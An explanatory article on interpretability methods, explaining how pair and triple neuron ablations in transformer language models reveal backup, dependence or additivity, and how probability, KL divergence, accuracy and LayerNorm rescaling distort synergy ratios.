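# Synergy and redundancy among neurons in transformer circuits: pair and triple ablation tests

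## Neurons, circuits and what a single ablation can show

In an ablation, a researcher disables part of a neural network and measures how much worse the network's output becomes. Ablation is a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. Many ablation studies of language models remove parts one at a time. Pair and triple ablations remove two or three together and compare the resulting damage with the damage from removing each part alone. The comparison matters because a part can look unimportant when removed alone if another part performs the same function.

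### The residual stream and its neurons

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector they receive. They add to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer $i$ as

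$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention heads, $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP, and $r^{(0)}$ is the vector for the token itself. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the sum at the final position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

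The MLP's output is also a sum, with one term for each of its thousands of neurons. Each neuron $k$ has an activation $h_k$, a single number that depends on the input, and an output direction $w_k$, a vector that stays fixed once training ends. The neuron adds $h_k w_k$ to the residual stream. In the gated MLPs of many current models, the activation is a product of two numbers and can be negative, in which case the neuron adds the reverse of its direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose negative activations add "John" to the stream, both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel.

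A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues define it more exactly as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are single units such as neurons, its edges carry causal influence between them, and the same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. They evaluate the circuit as a whole with two tests. To test faithfulness, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains; a perfect circuit scores 1. To test completeness, they ablate the circuit itself; a perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing outside it can produce the behaviour. If the circuit leaves out a backup component, the completeness score would rise above 0. Neither test separates one member's contribution from another's, so circuits that pass both can still differ in how their members combine to produce the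 behaviour.

### What replaces the missing activation

Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". To ablate a neuron on this prompt, a researcher replaces its activation with another number and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. There are three common choices for the replacement number.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
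- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a collection of prompts.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value that the neuron takes on one different prompt, for instance "Anna and Peter went to the office; Peter gave a letter to".

Patching, a closely related method, copies the value from a prompt that the researcher chooses deliberately, such as one whose correct answer is "John".

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is the simplest ablation, but the neuron may rarely take that value, in which case the later layers receive an input unlike any they received in training. Using the neuron's average activation makes the input less unusual. Resampling the activation from another prompt keeps the value realistic and removes only what the neuron conveys about the current prompt.

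These differences can decide the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B by their effect on two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the preference did not change. The activations were nearly the same for every question, and a neuron typically differed from its own average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model needed a roughly constant signal from these neurons, which zeroing removed. There is no sign that the signal distinguished Paris from Stockholm. A claim that a neuron matters is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the neuron's activation.

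### Three ways to measure the damage

The damage $D(S)$ is how much some measure of the output falls when we ablate a set $S$ of components. The usual measures for the example prompt are listed below.

The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It tracks the choice between the two names and nothing else.

The probability of the right token is the share that the model gives to "Mary" among all possible next tokens.

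The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution before the ablation, $P$, with the whole distribution after it, $Q$:

$\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$

with the sum running over all tokens $t$. It is zero when the ablation changes nothing and grows as the two distributions part, so here the damage is the divergence itself and not a fall in it. KL divergence needs no right answer. For the same reason it does not distinguish a change for the worse from a change for the better.

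Invented numbers show how far the three can disagree. The table treats all tokens other than the two names as one.

| | "Mary" | "John" | All others | Logit difference | KL from intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Ablation of component A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| Ablation of component B | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 3.0 | 0.38 |

The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so it can be calculated from the first two columns. Removing A shifts probability from Mary to John. Removing B halves the probability of both names, which leaves their ratio unchanged. A therefore matters a great deal by logit difference and B not at all, but B matters more by the other two measures. Both rankings are valid because A affects which of the two people receives the drink, while B affects whether a name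 comes next at all. A researcher has to decide which of these the supposed circuit is for.

### Why a ranking assumes that damages add

After choosing a replacement value and a measure, researchers can take the obvious next step of ablating each component alone, ranking the components by damage and treating the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. Ablating every neuron separately takes too much compute in large models, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Arora and colleagues build their circuits this way, adding the highest-scoring nodes until the circuit reaches the size they want. The scores still describe changes to one node at a time, with everything else in its normal state.

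A list of this kind is a good guide to groups if $D(i,j) = D(i) + D(j)$ for any two components $i$ and $j$, and likewise for larger sets. There is a respectable reason to hope so. Suppose two neurons write to the residual stream and no later component reads what they write. The stream is a sum, and the model computes the final logits from it by a linear map, apart from a normalising factor $s$ that rescales the whole vector. If $s$ stays fixed, zeroing neuron $k$ lowers the logit difference by

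$h_k \, w_k \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) / s$

where $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the directions along which the model reads off the two logits. Neither neuron's term contains the other's activation. Zero both and the loss is exactly the sum.

In a real model, later components read the residual stream nonlinearly. Attention patterns and the gates in later MLPs depend partly on what earlier layers wrote, and the normalising factor changes when a large contribution is removed. The effect of removing one component can therefore depend on whether another is present. Because the residual stream sums the components' outputs, the damage from ablating several of them can be additive, but it doesn't have to be.

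Additivity can fail in two directions, and a ranking by single ablations misleads differently in each. Suppose again that the intact model has a logit difference of 3 in favor of "Mary".

In the first case, two attention heads can each copy "Mary" to the output, and either is enough. Removing either one alone leaves the logit difference at 3 because the other compensates, so the damage is 0. Removing both eliminates the preference, and the damage is 3. Both heads therefore sit at the bottom of the ranking, next to components that have nothing to do with the task, and a researcher who keeps only the top of the list misses the whole mechanism. Yavuz notes that earlier work on this kind of sentence found backup heads in a real model, GPT-2 small, that take over when an experimenter ablates the primary ones. This is an example of what the literature calls self-repair.

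In the second case the two heads lie on one path. The earlier head detects that "John" has already occurred twice, and the later head uses that information to copy the other name. Neither head is useful without the other. Removing either one causes a damage of 3, which is the model's entire original preference, so removing both also causes a damage of 3. The single damages sum to 6, twice the original preference. Here the ranking does put the right components at the top, and both are necessary, but the scores can't be read as shares of the work because each one includes the whole loss.

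Even careful single ablations cannot show whether a component with a damage of 0 is idle or has a backup, or whether a damage of 3 reflects a component's own contribution or the value of a path it shares with others. Distinguishing these cases requires removing the components together as well. The simplest way to compare the results is the synergy ratio, which is the joint damage divided by the sum of the single damages. The same bias can affect the choice of which components to test together. Yavuz warns that selecting neurons by their individual effects, as he did, may miss neurons that matter only in combination.

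### Why neurons are units of study again

Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons that were as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. For some years, most researchers had thought single neurons were poor units for circuits because many of them respond to several seemingly unrelated things. They had turned instead to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at once. On tasks where Llama 3.1 8B must match a verb to its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"), a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Part of the gain in sparsity came from using the activations $h_k$ as the units. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's summed output, which required circuits about a hundred times larger.

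In October 2026, Cammarata made a bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) had one main job, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. The definition matters because, as *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out, firing on a coherent set of inputs and playing a single causal role are different criteria, and a unit can meet one and fail the other.

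Nanda also worries that correct labels for every neuron would still leave open what the neurons do together, a real difficulty that bears more directly on ablation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a deliberately absurd example in which a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Shone and Dunlap, who generally favour neurons as units, also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

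In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film changes the answer to "Simba" and leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. The 18 film-related neurons clearly matter as a group, but Yavuz observes that this result doesn't show whether removing 17 would have been enough, or four, or a different four. That depends on whether the effects of removing each part of the circuit add up, or whether the parts compensate for one another or depend on one another.

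## How the synergy ratio separates independence, backup and dependence

To test a pair, a researcher ablates component $i$ alone, then component $j$ alone, then both in the same run, and records the damages $D(i)$, $D(j)$ and $D(i,j)$. All three runs must use the same prompts, replacement value and output measure. Otherwise, a gap between the joint damage and the single damages could come from the change of method.

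### Interaction term, synergy ratio and conditional damage

The interaction term is the part of the joint damage that the single damages do not account for:

$I(i,j) = D(i,j) - D(i) - D(j)$

*Perturbation Probing* (2026), a study of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, uses the same expression. The synergy ratio makes the comparison by division instead:

$R(i,j) = \dfrac{D(i,j)}{D(i) + D(j)}$

Conditional damage is the further damage from ablating $j$ in a model that has already lost $i$:

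$D(j \mid i) = D(i,j) - D(i)$

A little algebra connects the three:

$D(j \mid i) = D(j) + I(i,j)$

$R(i,j) = 1 + \dfrac{I(i,j)}{D(i) + D(j)}$

Given the single damages, any one of these quantities therefore determines the other two. If the single damages sum to a positive number, a positive interaction term, a ratio above 1 and a conditional damage larger than the single damage are equivalent. The interaction term is also symmetric, meaning that ablating $i$ changes the damage from $j$ by as much as ablating $j$ changes the damage from $i$, so the term alone cannot show which component is the backup.

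Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove a general version for larger sets. If a researcher first removes a set $S$, the effect of ablating a further component $u$ changes by the sum of all the interactions that link $u$ to members of $S$, whether they involve two components, three or more. When $S$ has one member, only the pair interaction is left, which gives the formula above. (They track the changes in all the logits at once, where $D$ is a single number, but the algebra is the same.)

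Single ablations cannot distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, and Gong and colleagues prove that other measurements on the intact model can fail in the same way. Both components can cause no damage when ablated alone and have the same activation and gradient, so any score based only on these three measurements will be equal for both.

### Three toy circuits and a partial backup

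Small invented circuits show what synergy ratios to expect. Suppose neurons A and B each have an activation of 1, ablating a neuron sets its activation to 0, and $x$ is the sum of the two activations. The circuit outputs 1 when both neurons are intact, and the damage is the drop in output. Chen, Zhu and colleagues build such circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* from ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

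- In the sum circuit, the output is $x/2$, so each neuron supplies half.
- In the OR circuit, the output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which stays at 1 as long as either neuron is active.
- In the AND circuit, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which falls to 0 as soon as either neuron is missing.

Real backups are rarely as complete as the OR circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup attention heads as OR gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), but say the compensation seems to be lossy. They cite earlier work on self-repair in which the backup replaced about 0.7 of the original component's contribution. The partial backup in the table uses that figure. A normally produces all of the output and B contributes nothing, but when A is ablated, B restores 0.7 of the output.

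| Circuit | Damage from A | Damage from B | Joint damage | Interaction term | Synergy ratio | Damage from B once A is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| Partial backup | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The joint damage is 1 in every row, so ablating the whole group would not distinguish these circuits. The single damages do distinguish them, but only because we know that the intact output is 1 and that the circuit contains nothing else. Neither assumption is safe in a real model, so the researcher needs all three damages.

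In the OR row the ratio divides by 0. With a little noise, as in any real measurement, the ratio would be very large. But measured ratios can be modest even where backups are well documented. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues simultaneously ablated three heads that copy the correct name and eight known backups, and the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

The AND circuit's ratio of 0.5 is the lowest possible for a pair, provided that no damage is negative and that removing a second component never improves the output. Under those conditions, the joint damage is at least as large as the larger single damage, which is at least half the sum of the two single damages. The ratio has no upper limit, so 0.5 is as extreme at the low end as an infinite ratio is at the high end.

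For the same reason, two neurons can have a ratio only slightly below 1 even when one depends completely on the other. Suppose A is responsible for the whole output, and B supplies a signal worth 0.2 that reaches the output only through A. The individual damages are 1 and 0.2, and the joint damage is 1, so the ratio is 0.83, which looks nearly additive. But the conditional damage from B is 0 once A is ablated, so B's contribution depends entirely on A.

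### Conflicting uses of "synergy" and "redundancy"

In the OR circuit, ablating either neuron alone is harmless, but ablating both is catastrophic. The ablations can be called synergistic, as a pharmacologist would call two drugs that are far more toxic in combination, and the neurons can be called redundant, since either can replace the other. Both terms correctly describe a ratio above 1, and authors differ in which they use.

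The documentation of candle-mi, an interpretability library written in Rust, labels interactions by mechanism and calls superadditive damage "redundancy". The library's code for testing pairs of neurons in small recurrent networks uses changes in accuracy, which are negative when an ablation hurts, so superadditive damage gives a negative score, the opposite sign to the interaction term above. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) labels interactions by ablation. It studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and uses "synergistic" for joint effects above the sum of the separate effects and "redundancy" for joint effects below it. *Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) computes the interaction term for pairs of neurons in language models that rank documents, and interprets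 a positive value as synergy.

| Source | Quantity | Name for superadditive damage | Name for subadditive damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| candle-mi | Accuracy change for the pair, minus the two single changes | Redundancy | Ceiling effect |
| Kendiukhov | Size of the joint effect, divided by the summed sizes of the single effects | Synergy | Redundancy |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Interaction term | Synergy | Redundancy |

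Chowdhury and colleagues' description of a positive synergy ratio can mislead readers about the mechanism. They say the neurons "cooperate to produce information neither could alone". That describes the AND circuit, but their formula gives the AND circuit a score of −1 and the OR circuit +1. Their appendix describes positive values in the same way but omits the formula's leading minus sign, which reverses the scores.

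Kendiukhov found almost no superadditive effects in Geneformer and concludes that the model contains no AND gates, meaning logical gates that need several related features at once. In the toy circuits, however, a gate that needs both inputs produces subadditive damage. The absence of superadditive effects is therefore evidence against backups among the features he tested, but not against AND gates, which are one possible explanation for the subadditive effects he found.

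*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses "synergy" in the sense that Kendiukhov's conclusion would require. In its example of positive synergy in Llama-3.2-1B, a feature for words starting with J strengthens a later feature for given names. Its example of negative synergy pairs the same J feature with one specific to "Jacob", which it treats as redundant. Synergy also has a meaning in information theory, which researchers can calculate from a model's activations without ablating anything, as in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026).

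Using separate words for damage and mechanisms removes the confusion. Damage is superadditive when the ratio is above 1 and subadditive when it is below 1. Backup redundancy is one possible explanation of superadditive damage. Possible explanations of subadditive damage include dependence and saturation of the output measure, which candle-mi calls a "ceiling effect". The "synergy" in "synergy ratio" refers only to the ablations.

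### What removing and restoring can each detect

Chen and colleagues generalize from the toy circuits to how components combine in any circuit. They study edges, the connections from sender components to a receiver, and distinguish three types of gate that several senders can form. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only while all the senders are active. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each active sender adds its own share to the receiver's effect.

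Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising and denoising detect different gates. Noising is another name for ablation by resampling or patching, where the replacement value comes from an altered, or corrupted, prompt. It finds what is necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts a component's activation from the normal prompt to see whether that is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two experiments give the following results with the toy numbers.

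| Gate | Damage from removing one sender | Gain from restoring one sender |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Restoring one AND sender achieves nothing because the other is still missing. Removing one OR sender achieves nothing because the other is still there.

The pair test already gives the gain from restoring a component. If both components are missing and a researcher restores $i$, the damage falls from $D(i,j)$ to $D(j)$. The gain, $D(i,j) - D(j)$, is the conditional damage $D(i \mid j)$. A pair ablation therefore gives the same information as a small denoising experiment in which everything except the pair is intact. Full denoising starts from a fully corrupted run, so its results can differ.

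Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, and Chen and colleagues argue that this is why the resulting circuits leave out backups. Gradient estimates, like those Arora and colleagues use to choose neurons, fail on OR gates because they estimate each part's effect with all the other parts in place. A greedy search removes edges one at a time and leaves out those that seem not to matter. It keeps one sender in each OR gate, because removing that sender does damage once the other is gone. The order of the search determines which sender it keeps.

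A circuit that contains only one sender from each OR gate can be perfectly faithful, but it will not be complete. For AND gates, one sender is enough for completeness, because removing it disables the gate, but faithfulness requires all the senders.

Testing every combination of $N$ components would take $2^N$ ablations. Chen and colleagues instead run a discovery method twice, once with noising and once with denoising, which at most doubles the computation. They classify edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. They then used a gradient method to find circuits of 500 edges in GPT-2 small, removed each circuit, and tested the rest of the model on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Accuracy fell to 0.61 when they removed the circuit found by noising alone, and to 0.38 when they removed the circuit found by combining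 both methods, which contained more of the model's backup edges.

They also removed one or both of the edges into the same receiver and used KL divergence to measure how much of the receiver's effect on the output remained. Their values give the following damages and ratios.

| Type of gate in GPT-2 small | Single damages | Joint damage | Interaction term | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.48 and 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.44 | 0.53 |
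| OR | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 14 |
| ADDER | 0.33 and 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 1.05 |

These are close to the toy values. Part of the agreement is built in, because the classification relied on the effects of removing and restoring edges. The classification also depends on the sizes chosen for the two circuits. If the noising circuit has many more edges than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges appear only in the larger one and are classified as AND. Chen and colleagues handle this by giving the two circuits roughly equal numbers of edges. A synergy ratio does not require choosing circuit sizes, but it has to be measured separately for each pair.

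The three gates do not include the exclusive-or (XOR) gate, whose output depends on whether its inputs differ. Chen and colleagues mention it as a type that their method cannot identify. For example, a behaviour might work when two neurons are both active or both inactive, and fail when only one is active. Removing either neuron alone does full damage, so the single damages are 1 and 1, but removing both does none. The ratio is 0, below the limit of 0.5, because the second ablation improves the output. Noising and denoising would both flag these neurons, since any single change alters the output, so the method would classify them as an ADDER gate, which the joint ablation rules out.

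### When the ratio breaks down

The ratio of 14 for the OR edges is very imprecise, because Chen and colleagues give their values to two decimal places and the single damages of 0.01 are no larger than the rounding error. The true ratio could be anything from about 7 upwards. The interaction term is much less affected by rounding and lies between 0.24 and 0.28. Backup redundancy makes the single damages small, so the ratio is least precise in the cases that a search for backups is meant to find.

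The ratio can also mislead when damages are negative, which happens when ablating a component improves the output, for instance because the component normally pushes against the correct answer. Suppose the damages are 0.30 for A, −0.28 for B and 0.10 for both together. The single damages sum to 0.02, so the ratio is 5. If B's damage were −0.32, the sum would be −0.02 and the ratio −5, although the interaction term would rise only from 0.08 to 0.12. When both single damages are negative, the usual reading is reversed, and a ratio above 1 means that the joint damage is below the sum. For example, damages of −0.2 and −0.3 with a joint damage of −0.8 give a ratio of 1.6 and an interaction term of −0.3.

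Kendiukhov takes absolute values, which keeps the denominator positive but introduces a bias. Suppose one ablation raises a downstream feature by 0.3, another lowers it by 0.3, and the two effects add exactly. The joint effect is 0, so the ratio is also 0, and by his definitions the pair would count as highly redundant even though its effects are perfectly additive. More generally, exactly additive effects give a ratio below 1 whenever their signs differ, and never give one above 1.

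It is better to report the interaction term and the three damages alongside the ratio. The interaction term stays meaningful when the single damages are tiny or negative. However, it depends on the scale of the output measure and tends to be larger for components with larger effects, so the ratio remains useful for comparing strong pairs with weak ones. When the sum of the single damages is no larger than its measurement noise, only the interaction term is worth interpreting. Gong and colleagues avoid division by ranking candidates by how much the squared size of a component's effect grows after the primary set is removed.

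### Additive redundancy and independence

A ratio near 1 is easy to overinterpret. It shows that neither component backs up the other or depends on it for the prompts and measure used, unless backup and dependence are both present and cancel out. It does not show that the two components are related.

Suppose half of the test questions are about France and half are about Japan. One neuron is active only for France, the other only for Japan, and each is essential for its own country. Averaged over all the questions, ablating either neuron alone causes damage of 0.5, and ablating both causes damage of 1. The sum circuit gives the same values, although the two neurons here are never active on the same question.

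Additive redundancy is a stronger claim. Several neurons are additively redundant if they are active on the same inputs, push the same output in the same direction, and the damage from removing each one doesn't depend on which of the others are missing. The last condition distinguishes them from backups, since removing a backup does more damage when more of the others are missing. Independent neurons like the ones for France and Japan also meet the last condition, but not the first two. Those two need other evidence because no ablation ratio tests them.

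For the first condition, a researcher can calculate how strongly the neurons' activations correlate across prompts. For the second, it is possible to compare their output directions, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. Chowdhury and colleagues combine both in one of their scores:

$(1 - |\cos(w_i, w_j)|)\,\rho(h_i, h_j)$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the activations, and $w$ and $h$ are the output directions and activations as before. Their score favours neurons that are active together but write in different directions, because they are looking for neurons that complement each other. Additive redundancy would instead show up as a high correlation together with a high cosine. The signs of the cosine and of the activations would also matter, since two neurons that write in opposite directions cancel each other out.

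Two neurons can share a function even if the cosine between their output directions is low. For example, one may raise the logit of "Mary" while the other lowers the logit of "John". Their directions can be almost perpendicular, but both neurons increase the logit difference. Projecting each neuron's output onto $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ would reveal this. The projection covers only a neuron's direct effect on the logits, so it can miss two neurons in early layers that influence the answer through the same later component.

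Chen and colleagues compared the ADDER edges in GPT-2 small with an earlier map of what each head does. Some of these edges run to the output from the three name-copying heads, which all do the same job. Others feed a single head with the results of quite different jobs, including detecting that a name has occurred twice and suppressing the repeated name. Additive damage in this circuit would therefore not have shown whether edges shared a function. Strongly superadditive damage would have been a fairly good sign that they did, because OR gates almost always joined edges with the same function.

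## How the output measure and the replacement value distort additivity

Two neurons can have exactly additive effects on the logits and still have a synergy ratio far from 1, because most output measures are nonlinear functions of the logits. This nonlinearity alone can make additive effects look like backup or dependence. Residual stream normalisation and the choice of replacement value can also create false interactions.

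### Probability and log probability

Suppose a model chooses only between "Mary" and "John", and "Mary" leads by a logit difference, or margin, of $m$. The probability of "Mary" is then

$p = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$

This function is an S-shaped curve, steepest at $m = 0$ and nearly flat at both ends. If two neurons each contribute 1.5 to a margin of 3, ablating one lowers the margin to 1.5 and ablating both lowers it to 0, so the logit damages are exactly additive. But the probability falls from 0.953 to 0.818 and then to 0.5. The single damages are 0.135 each and the joint damage is 0.453, which gives a ratio of 1.68. The second ablation lowers the probability more than the first because the curve gets steeper as the margin approaches 0.

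Suppose two neurons each contribute 2 to a margin of 0.5. The probability falls from 0.622 to 0.182 after one ablation and to 0.029 after both. The ratio of the joint drop to the sum of the single drops is 0.67, because the first ablation removes most of the probability and leaves little for the second to remove.

Another common measure is the rise in the negative log probability of the right token, the loss that language models are trained to reduce. In a two-way choice it equals $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, a curve that gets steeper as the margin $m$ falls. Two neurons that each add a fixed amount to the margin therefore always have a ratio above 1 on this measure.

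| Measure | Margin 3, neurons add 1.5 each | Margin 0.5, neurons add 2 each |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 1.68 | 0.67 |
| Negative log probability | 2.11 | 1.24 |
| KL divergence from intact | 3.07 | 1.64 |

All the ratios in a column describe the same mechanism. A paper that reports only probabilities could wrongly present the first pair as backups and the second pair as dependent on each other.

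### Accuracy

Accuracy distorts additivity even more because it only records whether the margin is above 0. Suppose the margin is 2.0 and twelve neurons each add 0.3 to it. Together they add 3.6, so the rest of the model favours the wrong answer by 1.6. Ablating any six of them leaves a margin of 0.2, so the model still answers correctly, but ablating a seventh lowers the margin to −0.1 and makes the answer wrong.

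Each ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.3 however many neurons are already missing, so no neuron ever contributes more than its usual 0.3. Measured by accuracy, the damage is 0 for any single neuron or pair and 1 for any seven neurons. Accuracy therefore makes these neurons look like backups that compensate for lost neurons until too few are left.

Averaging over many prompts smooths the sudden drop but doesn't remove the problem. If each neuron adds $d$ to the margin of every prompt, ablating one neuron causes errors on the prompts whose margin was between 0 and $d$, and ablating two causes errors on those between 0 and $2d$. With $F(d)$ as the share of prompts whose margin is between 0 and $d$, the ratio is

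$R = \dfrac{F(2d)}{2F(d)}$

If 1% of prompts have margins between 0 and 0.3 and 4% have margins between 0 and 0.6, two neurons that each add 0.3 to the margin have a ratio of 2. The ratio is 1 only if there are as many prompts between $d$ and $2d$ as between 0 and $d$. Accuracy can also make the ratio too low. For the pair in the right-hand column of the table, ablating either neuron is enough to change the answer, so the ratio is 0.5, as for an AND gate.

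### KL divergence

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits, so doubling the change quadruples the damage. To see why, let $v_t$ be the change that an ablation causes in the logit of token $t$. Substituting the new logits into the definition of KL divergence gives

$\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q) = \ln \sum_t P(t)\, e^{v_t} - \sum_t P(t)\, v_t$

This is exact. When the changes are small, expanding the exponential and the logarithm cancels the first-order terms and leaves

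$\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top F v, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top$

where $p$ is the vector of intact probabilities. The expression $v^\top F v$ is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its intact probability. Adding the same amount to every logit has no variance and therefore no effect, as it should. The matrix $F$ is called the Fisher matrix, and Gong and colleagues also use it to measure the size of ablation effects.

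If ablating $i$ changes the logits by $v_i$, ablating $j$ changes them by $v_j$, and the two changes add exactly, the ratio is

$R = \dfrac{(v_i + v_j)^\top F (v_i + v_j)}{v_i^\top F v_i + v_j^\top F v_j} = 1 + \dfrac{2\, v_i^\top F v_j}{v_i^\top F v_i + v_j^\top F v_j}$

For $n$ equal changes in the same direction, the joint KL divergence is $n^2$ times that of a single change and the sum of the individual divergences is $n$ times it, so the ratio is $n$, or 2 for a pair. Changes that are orthogonal under the Fisher metric ($v_i^\top F v_j = 0$) give a ratio of 1. Two opposite changes of equal size cancel and give a ratio of 0.

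The variance of a sum of $n$ changes is at most $n$ times the sum of their variances. Within this approximation, additive effects on the logits therefore cannot produce a ratio above $n$, and only a ratio above $n$ is evidence of more than curvature. A pair with a KL ratio of 1.8 might have no interaction in the logits. When the changes are unequal, additive effects cannot even reach $n$. If one change is three times the size of the other and in the same direction, curvature gives a ratio of only 1.6, so a true interaction could raise the ratio above 1.6 and still go unnoticed if the ratio stays below 2.

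The approximation fails for large changes, particularly when the model is confident. The table's pair with a margin of 3 has an exact KL ratio of 3.07, even though its effects on the logits are additive. With a margin of 6 and contributions of 3 each, the ratio is 8.7. Even contributions of 0.1 each to a margin of 3 give a ratio of 2.06.

Researchers who have saved all the logits from the single ablations can avoid the approximation. They can add $v_i$ and $v_j$ to the intact logits, convert the result to probabilities, and compute the KL divergence that an additive pair would produce, without running the model again. Only the gap between this prediction and the measured joint divergence has to be explained by an interaction. This check would be worth making for the OR edges that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, whose ratio of about 14 also comes from a KL-based measure.

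Gong and colleagues rank backups by a growth score that avoids the problem. They subtract logits before squaring and use the same Fisher matrix with and without the primary heads, so the score is 0 if the effects on the logits are additive.

The curvature carries some information about the mechanism. If two neurons are additive in the logits but have a KL ratio near 2, their logit changes must be similar and occur on the same prompts. Neurons that affect the logits on different prompts, like the ones for France and Japan, have a KL ratio of 1. The two ratios together can help distinguish additive redundancy from independence, although neither can alone.

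### How LayerNorm rescales the remaining components

Using the logit difference as the measure removes the distortions described so far, but not those from normalisation. LayerNorm, or a close variant called RMSNorm in many current models, divides the residual stream vector by a scale $s$ proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a component usually shortens the vector, so the model divides everything that remains by a smaller $s$ and amplifies it.

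Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect for a component that influences the output only directly. Written for the logit difference, their formula gives the damage

$D = \dfrac{s}{s'}\, d - \left(\dfrac{s}{s'} - 1\right) L$

where $L$ is the intact logit difference, $d$ is the component's own contribution to it, and $s'$ is the scale after the ablation. The last term is the gain from amplifying the existing logits. Suppose a component contributes 0.3 to a logit difference of 3, and ablating it reduces the scale by 10%. The remaining 2.7, divided by 0.9, is 3 again, so the damage is 0. The component appears to have a perfect backup, but no other component has changed its output.

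Rescaling can also make an additive pair look interactive. Suppose two components each contribute 1.5 to a logit difference of 3, and the scale falls by 10% when one is missing and by 20% when both are. The single damages are 1.33 each and the joint damage is 3, which is 1.13 times their sum. The ratio can also fall below 1. If each component contributes only 0.4 to the same logit difference, and the scale falls by 10% with one missing and 22% with both, the ratio is 0.81. A single neuron would probably change the scale less than this, but a large set of neurons or an entire attention head can change it considerably.

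The replacement value affects how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and examined the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though that head had been pushing it up. Only LayerNorm could have caused this, because no other component came after the head. Across models, Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

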